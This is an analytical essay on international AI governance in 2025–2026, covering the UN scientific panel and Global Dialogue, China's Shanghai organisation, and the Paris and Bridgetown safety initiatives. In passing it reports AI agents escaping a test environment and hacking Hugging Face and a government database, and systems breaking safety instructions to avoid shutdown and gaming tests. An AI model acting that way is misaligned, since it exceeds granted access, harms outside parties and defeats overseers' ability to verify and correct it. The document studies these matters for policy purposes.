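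Catastrophic risk is thus returning to the summits, which owes more to events in the frontier states and the worries of a few rich governments than to the developing countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi. Rösti was speaking days after several technology executives had called for a slowdown, and in November 2026 the French president gathered governments and companies behind a new Paris Call on AI safety, separate from the 2025 statement, as Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell'AI* (2026) reports. It is unknown whether the ninety signatories of New Delhi would support this renewed focus on catastrophic risk. The 2028 host will be the United Arab Emirates, whose data centres a training halt would have to cover.

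## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI, and China's alternative

The host of an AI summit chooses the guests and themes, whereas every member state has a seat at the United Nations by right, including states that no host would think to invite. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, and by July 2026 the panel had reported and the first meeting had taken place. This process is the nearest thing in AI to what advocates of broad engagement want, so its first results help show what such engagement yields. Within two weeks of the UN meeting, China launched a possible competitor, an AI organisation based in Shanghai.

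### From two resolutions to two bodies

The United States and China, the two frontier states, each brought a resolution on AI to the General Assembly in 2024. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, promoted safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, called for international cooperation on capacity-building. Both passed without a vote, and later UN texts cover both subjects.

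The plan for new institutions came mainly from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the body's final report with moving the debate from principles to institutional design. They work for an advocacy group that had proposed an international panel to the advisory body. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to set up an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

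Spain and Costa Rica led another eleven months of negotiations on the details, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the Group of 77 and China, the bloc that negotiates for developing countries, said that it had shown "considerable flexibility" but still insisted on capacity-building and meaningful participation. The United States let the resolution pass. This was probably deliberate, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it.

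The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel a narrow job. Its 40 members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs if they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so members may write that a safeguard does not work but may not tell governments which law to pass.

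The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting that lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss seven topics, including safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models. They do not negotiate a text, but two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary.

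These terms leave out most of what an agreement on AI safety would need. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Armies use the same chips and models, so a training halt that exempted military projects would have a large gap. Neither body can test a model, demand information from a company or inspect a data centre. Both must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations for support.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is permanent. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed expert discussion in which participants noted that the panel's members have three-year terms, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

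### The panel, the vote and the warning

An open call for panel members drew more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres recommended 40 of them after three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The resolution allowed no more than two members of the same nationality, barred UN employees and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The 40 come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members come from African states. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

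On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The UN recorded 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries. The other 72 members did not vote, so the appointments had the support of nearly all the states that voted and about three-fifths of the membership.

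The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Associated Press, she also said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

The objection about authority does not fit the panel, which has no authority over anyone and may not even recommend a policy. It makes more sense as a warning about what might come next, and Guterres does want to go further. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he told the Security Council that governments should work towards a multilateral framework for AI risks with credible and independent oversight. A day earlier, he had asked governments to develop it within a year, according to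 Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The complaint about selection has some support from states that backed the panel. Ukraine said it abstained because the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. China's delegate instead wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

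The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. It wrote that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). One danger is that advanced systems may let novices cause harm through cyberattacks or biotechnology. Another is loss of control. The panel found no reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal on their own, will follow instructions.

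The panel cites laboratory experiments in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also cites the growing ability of leading systems to recognise a test and produce misleading results that favour their continued operation. That ability is a problem for any verification regime that relies on testing, because an inspector might learn only how a model behaves under inspection. Verifying a limit on computing power would avoid this problem, since it depends on counting chips and measuring their use.

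The members also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that institutions for independent assessment are still "embryonic". These findings support the version of the compliance reason based on governments' ability to apply rules.

The panel's job is to summarise existing research, so the value of its work lies in who wrote it. Experts from Burkina Faso, Iran, Pakistan and Russia put their names to a warning about catastrophic harm less than five months after governments in New Delhi had agreed a declaration that did not contain the word "safety". The experts acted in a personal capacity, so the warning binds no government, and the disclaimer describes only broad agreement among them.

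One of the twelve paragraphs in the executive summary covers catastrophic outcomes. The co-chairs went further in a UN press release (2026). Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increased, and Ressa said the risks to "our species" were too high.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN's official event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives the number of countries as 163. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers.

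Other counts differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Attendance was not universal on any count. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but on the official count about 30 were missing (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

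Guterres reportedly said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, but the published text of his opening speech does not include that figure. In the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript of that day's press briefing, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, recalled a looser version, in which Guterres told him that more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs not long before. The figure of 111 is hard to believe if taken literally, since every UN member could take part when the General Assembly adopted its AI resolutions. It makes better sense as a count of countries outside the smaller initiatives, and it is close to the 118 that had joined none of the seven main ones.

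The organisers grouped the seven topics into four themes: AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Safety therefore had about a quarter of the programme. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group consulted to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

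Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many organisations in the Global South may therefore have put safety ahead of capacity while their governments did the opposite. "Safety" here probably covers deepfakes and chatbots for children as well as loss of control. Even so, the split is a reason not to assume that a government's priorities are those of its people.

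The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified: the promise of AI for development; the need for investment to close divides in computing power and skills; the protection of human rights, and especially of children; and the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it. The list does not mention severe harm, loss of control or the testing of frontier models, although Guterres had asked for all countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks.

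Some participants took up his request. In the UN's transcript of a session on the second day, the co-chair Rebecca Finlay singled out his call for common baselines. Notes from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) record a speaker who asked for a path towards an AI governance agency and argued that verification could help rebuild trust between states. The co-chairs presumably did not hear enough agreement on these ideas to list them. A summary of what 163 delegations have in common tends to include only what nobody opposes, so the omission of these ideas is only weak evidence that governments reject them.

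Developing countries that ask for help building AI capacity may also be asking for help with safety. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists help with evaluating models, setting standards for government purchases and reporting incidents among developing countries' needs. Aneja, who founded a research group in India, told the meeting that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed AI divides. A government with its own evaluators could check a company's claims about a model, which cheaper access to the model would not by itself make possible.

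### A fund without money

The UN has little money of its own for this. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* reports that this sum is less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, expected the fund to start work before the second Dialogue but could not yet give figures. No government appears to have publicly pledged money. Because Guterres is stepping down, Hickok and colleagues expected in November that his successor would have to build on the plan.

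The $3 billion is small beside private investment in AI infrastructure, which Guterres put at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Divided among 130 countries, it would give each about $23 million. That could train regulators and pay for a small testing unit, but it would not build a data centre capable of training a frontier model. This limit has an advantage for AI safety, because the money would strengthen oversight without adding competitors at the frontier. But the limit would disappoint governments that want to build large models of their own.

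Guterres has also invited states to nominate centres for a UN-supported network on capacity-building, and more than 20 had done so by July. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that commitments on AI needed financing and measurable progress. The fund has a target, but so far neither it nor the network has a public budget.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

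China made its own proposal to the same governments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. These countries may still need to ratify the agreement before they become members. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier, and President Xi Jinping had promoted it at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

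Participants in the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the list had few high-level signatories, concentrated among large emerging economies, with few African countries and no Western ones. They thought the launch was mainly for show and that the organisation did not yet offer clear commitments.

Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperating on innovation that will help countries develop AI at home and narrow an "intelligence gap". At the conference, the government also published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. A developing country that signed in July therefore received a place in the organisation and a general promise of cooperation, but no published figure for how much money or computing power it would get.

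Some participants thought that China had done more to build other countries' AI capacity through its open models, which anyone may download, than through diplomacy. If so, governments can get the most valuable thing China offers without joining its organization in Shanghai, and China cannot easily use it to obtain commitments on safety or anything else in return.

The United States' competing offer is Pax Silica, its alliance for semiconductor supply chains. Ten partners, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department then announced grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs. After the US government held up the release of an American frontier model, many signatories also wanted assurance that they would keep their access to such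 models. A frontier state can withdraw that access, which makes it a stronger bargaining tool than an open model.

In Shanghai, Guterres welcomed China's organisation as a continuation of efforts at cooperation, according to Trend's *UN chief calls for inclusive global governance of artificial intelligence in Shanghai*. Tanner and colleagues, by contrast, see in it an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure, and some of their participants feared that the organisation and Pax Silica would together divide AI governance into two camps.

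### Whether safety can compete without benefits

A safety agenda that offers developing countries nothing they want will probably lose their governments' attention to rival offers. Governments ranked capacity first in the UN's consultation, and both frontier states are offering developing countries technology to win their support. But small states can belong to several groups at once, so joining one for its benefits need not end their interest in safety. Costa Rica helped to negotiate the UN resolution, joined Pax Silica in June and supplied a minister to co-chair the Geneva discussion on safe AI in July. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. The weak African turnout in Shanghai suggests that promised benefits do little to attract governments unless resources back them.

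The benefits can also include safety. Straight after the Dialogue, the ITU held its AI for Good summit in Geneva, where a Chinese state-backed academy launched an initiative to pool tools and expertise for evaluating models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, connects the initiative to an ITU standard for benchmarking AI models, whose supporters are turning it into a shared testing system. China was offering help with evaluation through a UN agency in the same week that developing countries were asking for it.

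Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Governments that care about loss of control therefore have a practical reason to offer other countries help with testing, since a country that adopts different benchmarks may never test for that risk. Joint evaluations would also build the skills that a verification regime needs.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes combining the two agendas in one instrument that governments could negotiate. It would set a common framework for evaluating frontier models and link governance to equitable access. The link to access would give a developing country a reason to support the evaluation rules even if it never expects to train a frontier model. However, granting access risks spreading dangerous capabilities, and the two states that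 would have to grant it are the least willing to be bound. Such a bargain depends mostly on Washington and Beijing, and neither has offered one at the UN.

### Criticism and replies

Baerbock acknowledged the most common criticism when she was asked in Geneva how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI, saying that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. The process partly avoids this problem, because the panel needs only broad agreement among its members and the co-chairs can write a summary without every government's approval. Baerbock also argued that groups of states from different regions could move ahead without waiting for the rest, as they had on climate and human rights. But this would be harder for a training halt,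 because states that stopped training would give up an advantage to those that did not.

Good evidence supports the complaint that participation is symbolic. The fuller event report by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, finds that multilateral AI governance has created places to talk but has not shown how contributions shape outcomes. Aneja and Gupta add that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also question its assumption that more access to AI is good for poor countries, and note that it barely addressed which companies and governments cause the harms under discussion. Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' account were more positive, seeing Geneva as the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Both views can be true, since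 these governments now have a hearing but do not yet have any control over decisions.

Critics have also attacked the exclusion of civil society, mainly from a different body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July 2026. The commission brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives from firms such as Nvidia and Amazon, but has no civil society or academic members. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert on the scientific panel, signed an open letter of protest. The Dialogue was more open, at least during consultation, when civil society supplied the most submissions.

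American opposition is the most serious problem. Aneja and Gupta write that the United States was absent from Geneva, while Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser attended and spoke about adoption and economic growth. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since neither claims that Washington took a leading part. The experts agreed that any multilateral forum would have a better chance of success with American engagement, and they doubted that the UN could produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues. One suggested that the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

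### Which reasons the process serves

Of the reasons to engage states outside the AI frontier, the UN process best serves fairness. Countries that had no part in the summits or the G7's schemes now have a scientific assessment written partly by their own nationals and a meeting where they can speak. Both have value whether or not they lead to a treaty. Like the summits, though, they give participating countries no say over what the leading companies build.

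The process could also help states comply with AI safety rules, although it has produced none so far. Officials who read the panel's report will have a common account of why safeguards fail, and if the fund ever pays for trained evaluators, they would help states apply rules.

The UN process has done very little for coverage. It imposes no obligations on the states that host data centres, it excludes military AI, and Taiwan has no seat in it. An agreement on large training runs would have to deal directly with those states, with Taiwan, and with the firms involved.

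There is also little sign of pressure on the frontier states. The United States accepted the resolution in August 2025 but opposed the panel in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay. This isolation did not make Washington more cooperative, and seven months later President Trump dismissed AI's risks at the General Assembly. China votes with the majority and praises the UN's role, but it has accepted no limits on its own AI development through the process, so its support has required little of it.

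The UN's timeline gives some support to the lead-time premise. It took the UN more than 21 months after the Global Digital Compact to produce a report and hold the first Dialogue, a two-day discussion. Inspections would take longer, which is a reason to start early but also to doubt that the UN could deliver them in time.

Of the reasons to engage states outside the frontier, their votes have had the clearest result so far, because 117 governments voted to appoint a panel that a frontier state did not want. Votes will matter again in 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May. The resolution requires the co-chairs, who are from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The General Assembly can then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Judging by what governments agreed on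 in Geneva, access and capacity will easily be included in those priorities. Supporters of safety will have to push for the testing of frontier models to be included, and they will need developing countries' votes or consent.

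## The 2026 calls for control of frontier AI and the Bridgetown summit

In July 2026, the month the first UN Dialogue met in Geneva, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their own models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Governments had been writing about the risk of losing control of AI since Bletchley Park, and now they had actual incidents to cite. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that one of the company's safety executives put the chance above 10 per cent. Days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development.

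The responses came from outside the two frontier states. Between September and November 2026, Norway and Finland, then France, then Barbados and the UN brought governments together to discuss the safety of the most capable models.

### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating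 an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The actual proposal is weaker. UN members would only "explore" the idea, and the institution would respond to a dangerous model by calling a meeting. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any binding testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The demand on companies includes the word "mandatory", but the signatories do not promise laws to back it. They also did not ask for a slowdown, although several of the companies' chief executives had just done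 so.

Still, none of the four AI summits had produced a declaration proposing a verification institution. The call also covers both safety and capacity. Developing countries had asked in Geneva for help evaluating models, and 20 governments now endorsed that request as part of controlling frontier AI, but offered no money for it.

### Who signed and who stayed away

Twenty-two people initially signed the call. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, incorrectly counted 21 countries. The list stayed open, and by November the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' unsigned report *UN Secretary-General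 to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The first signatories were mostly European, with a handful of governments from other regions. They did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico or Nigeria. Kenya and South Africa were the only African states on the list, and no Latin American or Caribbean state signed in September.

Not every government that stayed away disagreed with the call. France launched its own seven weeks later, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Governments like to lead their own initiatives, as the summit hosts had already shown. The absence of India and Brazil is harder to explain, and it matters more to anyone who hopes the Global South will come to regard the call as its own.

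The Netherlands, because of ASML, and the United Arab Emirates, because of its data centres, are the two signatories most important for coverage. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Malaysia did not sign, although an agreement on large training runs would need to cover their factories or data centres. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave nearly the same coverage argument as his country's reason for joining, writing that the risks cross borders and that effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation.

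### Had the signatories been engaged before?

If early engagement builds later support, the September signatories should include many states that took part in earlier safety diplomacy. As a rough check, the table compares the 20 states with the participants at Bletchley Park, the founding members of the safety institute network, the signatories of the Seoul ministers' statement (as listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*), and the signatories of the 2025 Paris statement (as listed by the Prime Minister of Canada). It leaves out the EU, which belonged to all four groups.

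| Earlier group | States in it | First signatories of the September call among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 10 (Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates) |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 9 (the same states without Ireland) |
| Institute network, 2024 | 9 | 4 (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore) |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 16 (all except Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova and Türkiye) |

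Ten of the 28 states at the Bletchley Park summit were among the first signatories (36 per cent), compared with 10 of the other 165 UN members (6 per cent). Of these 20 signatories, only Bahrain, Iceland and Moldova had signed nothing at the first three summits.

Norway and Finland, which wrote the call, had neither been at Bletchley Park nor helped to found the institute network. Four more of the ten newcomers on the list (Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia) are their Nordic and Baltic neighbours, which suggests that Støre and Stubb began with the governments they knew best. Regional ties explain as much of the list as three years of AI diplomacy do.

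The record is worst for the countries that advocates of engagement care about most. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all took part at Bletchley Park, and all but Brazil also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Of these eight, only Kenya was among the first signatories in September. Kenya was also the only one that belonged to the institute network. This is consistent with the idea that working membership does more to win support than a summit invitation, but one case is not enough to establish it.

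None of this shows that attending a summit caused a government to sign. Britain invited states that already had an interest in AI or some influence in technology, and such states would be more likely to sign in 2026 even if they had not attended the Bletchley Park summit. The test also measures how quickly governments joined, so it cannot distinguish those that refused from those that were slow to respond or were not asked in time. Twelve states joined later, and some of the missing seven may be among them. A better test would require knowing which governments Norway and Finland approached and how each one answered.

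### The General Assembly and the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Gill gave a higher figure, telling the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

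Neither the UN nor Gill appears to have explained the gap. The chair of the debate announced the figure of 128 when he closed it, so a later, more careful count could have found a few more. Gill's figure may also include leaders who raised AI at other meetings that week, since Head Topics attributes it to the Assembly's whole high-level week. Either way, about two-thirds of the speakers brought up AI, and the gap does not affect the argument for engagement.

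Mentioning AI in a speech does not necessarily mean supporting its control. Gill said that the countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks", and the Head Topics report described this as 135 leaders raising concerns. But a speech that praised AI's promise for farming would count as a mention, and so would President Trump's. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the Assembly that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge, but that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on rules designed elsewhere, The Straits Times reported. Belize was not among the first signatories of the September call. More than a hundred governments mentioned AI in their speeches, and 20 signed a text about controlling it in the same week.

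On 23 September the Security Council held what the Center on International Cooperation calls its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France held the Council's presidency, and the French foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to work together. Michael Kratsios, for the White House, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the Center describes China as taking the opposite position in reply.

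On the same day, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who had signed the call two days earlier, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database in his country. Australia trains no frontier models, but it could now present itself as an injured party rather than as a state asking to be consulted. The UN's scientific panel had meanwhile published an account of how the OpenAI agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, so governments without their own evaluators did not have to rely on the company's version.

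Broad support nevertheless counts for less in the Council than in any other UN body, because the United States and China can each veto any binding measure there. The two countries were already dealing with AI incidents through a narrow bilateral arrangement.

### The Paris Call

President Macron had wanted international rules before the break-ins. WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 he pressed the wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI, and that Altman told the same meeting the world needed an "international forum". On 9 November Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, drawing on the French presidency's communiqué, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with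 the American treasury secretary, researchers and executives of seven companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to publish what they know about the abilities, limits and risks of their systems, help qualified outside experts evaluate them, build ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Both groups agreed to work on a common framework for evaluations covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, to publish the non-sensitive results in one public repository, and to improve early warning of serious incidents.

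The liability promise is the most useful one to a state outside the frontier, which would otherwise have to sue a foreign company under foreign law. The evaluation work builds on the international network of institutes that grew out of the early summits. The French presidency presented the call as the first to bring together company commitments on an international response. The companies' commitments in Seoul went further in one respect, because they included a promise to hold back models that were too dangerous. ABC Color's account of the Paris Call mentions no such promise.

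*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, and that the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks means of enforcement. The facts support CeSIA, since the presidency's communiqué gives neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so the governments involved did not all have the same regime in mind.

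The list of signatories grew slowly. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers, and at the summit Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The number of states may be the same in both counts, since a country can have both its president and its prime minister on a list, as Finland did in September.

Macron also argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. This would add some of the enforcement that the call lacks, and it is the most concrete version so far of the argument that states outside the frontier can exert pressure. Companies want European customers, so a group of non-frontier states with large markets could impose terms on American developers without waiting for the US government to act. The published accounts do not show that the other signatories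 support the idea. The requirement would also not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and the July break-in came from a test.

### Bridgetown

The United Nations and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Gill told Goldberg that Barbados was a natural host because it has long argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the solutions, and because safety debates usually centre on the countries that build the most advanced systems. The organisers thus chose the location on grounds of fairness. They expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They kept military uses of AI off the agenda, as the UN had done with its panel and Dialogue.

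António Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report from the UN's news service, lists its parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Gill said that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Each country would build its own safety infrastructure, using common terms and comparable evaluations so that governments can use each other's results. Countries could cover any remaining risks through insurance or better emergency planning.

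Guterres asked governments in his speech to develop the framework within the next year, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, which cites AFP. But in the UN's own report of his remarks to reporters at the close, he asked them only to "begin discussions". The weaker wording may be the more realistic, because his term ends in December and his successor will have to take the proposal to governments. Even so, the process lags far behind what campaigners wanted. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. Five weeks before that deadline, the UN was inviting governments to start discussing a non-binding framework.

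Bridgetown produced no negotiated outcome, and the organisers had not planned one. This avoided the bargaining over wording that had left the New Delhi declaration with little substance, but it also means no government is on record as accepting the framework. Gill expected the ideas to lead to action during 2027, at the second UN Dialogue, the Swiss summit and finally the British G20 summit in Manchester in December.

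When asked, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the company's models with a "kill switch" in an emergency. She said that being able to stop the service "has to be a condition of the sale".

A right to cut off a model would protect a government against the systems it has bought, such as one running a tax office or a port. It would not stop an agent that attacks from a server abroad, as happened to Hugging Face, and it would not work on an open model that anyone can download. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little bargaining power of its own. A developer that refused the clause would lose almost nothing unless many small states asked for it together or a large market such as the EU wrote it into law. Mottley and the Paris Call already agree on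 liability, and a small state might get further by pressing the 18 leaders to keep their promise.

To show how unready many governments are, Gill cited the World Development Report 2026, which counts 500 incident response teams, the specialists who deal with events such as cyber breaches, in high-income countries and six in low-income countries, according to Head Topics. The World Bank's high-income group has more than 80 economies and its low-income group about 25, so this is about six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries. A government without a team might not notice that an AI agent had entered its systems, let alone report it to an international register. The incident reporting that the September call and the Paris Call both favour therefore depends on capacity that many states lack. Little was announced to remedy this. Guterres said that the UN's capacity-building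 network had grown to 27 centres, according to WAM (2026), and he again proposed his fund.

Gill wanted the summit to take what he called a broader view of AI risk, one that includes any system deployed without safeguards or local understanding, and half of the programme dealt with access and languages. When the AI summits widened their agenda in the same way, catastrophic risk dropped off it, but in Bridgetown it remained on the agenda. Guterres told reporters that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this is an argument for slowing development, but his framework has no instrument for doing so.

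### Incidents or diplomacy

The timing suggests that the July break-ins prompted the calls for control. Summit texts had grown steadily weaker on safety until February 2026, but within about ten weeks of the break-ins 20 governments were calling for mandatory testing. The September call cites the break-ins in its opening lines. Støre said that AI companies' warnings had prompted him, and Gill described the hacking incidents as the "backstory" of Bridgetown. Two states from outside the original safety circle took the lead within one summer. This favours the sceptics, who hold that a crisis can persuade governments without years of cultivation.

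Earlier diplomacy supplied much of what the governments asked for. Thresholds had been discussed in Seoul, the institute network works on independent testing, and the call refers UN members to "existing international mechanisms". Macron and Altman had both asked for international rules in June, before the break-ins. Without the summits that began at Bletchley Park and these June appeals, the September text might have taken longer or asked for less, though it is impossible to know how much less.

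On the lead-time premise, governments evidently do not need years of preparation to sign a short text that asks nothing difficult of them. Most of the duties in the September call would fall on companies in other countries. The six response teams are evidence on the half of the premise that concerns skills, and nobody can train an evaluator in ten weeks, whatever the shock. It is also uncertain how long the alarm will last. A government that signed out of fear in September may lose interest if 2027 passes quietly, which is the weakness Buchanan and Keohane see in support that rests on fear.

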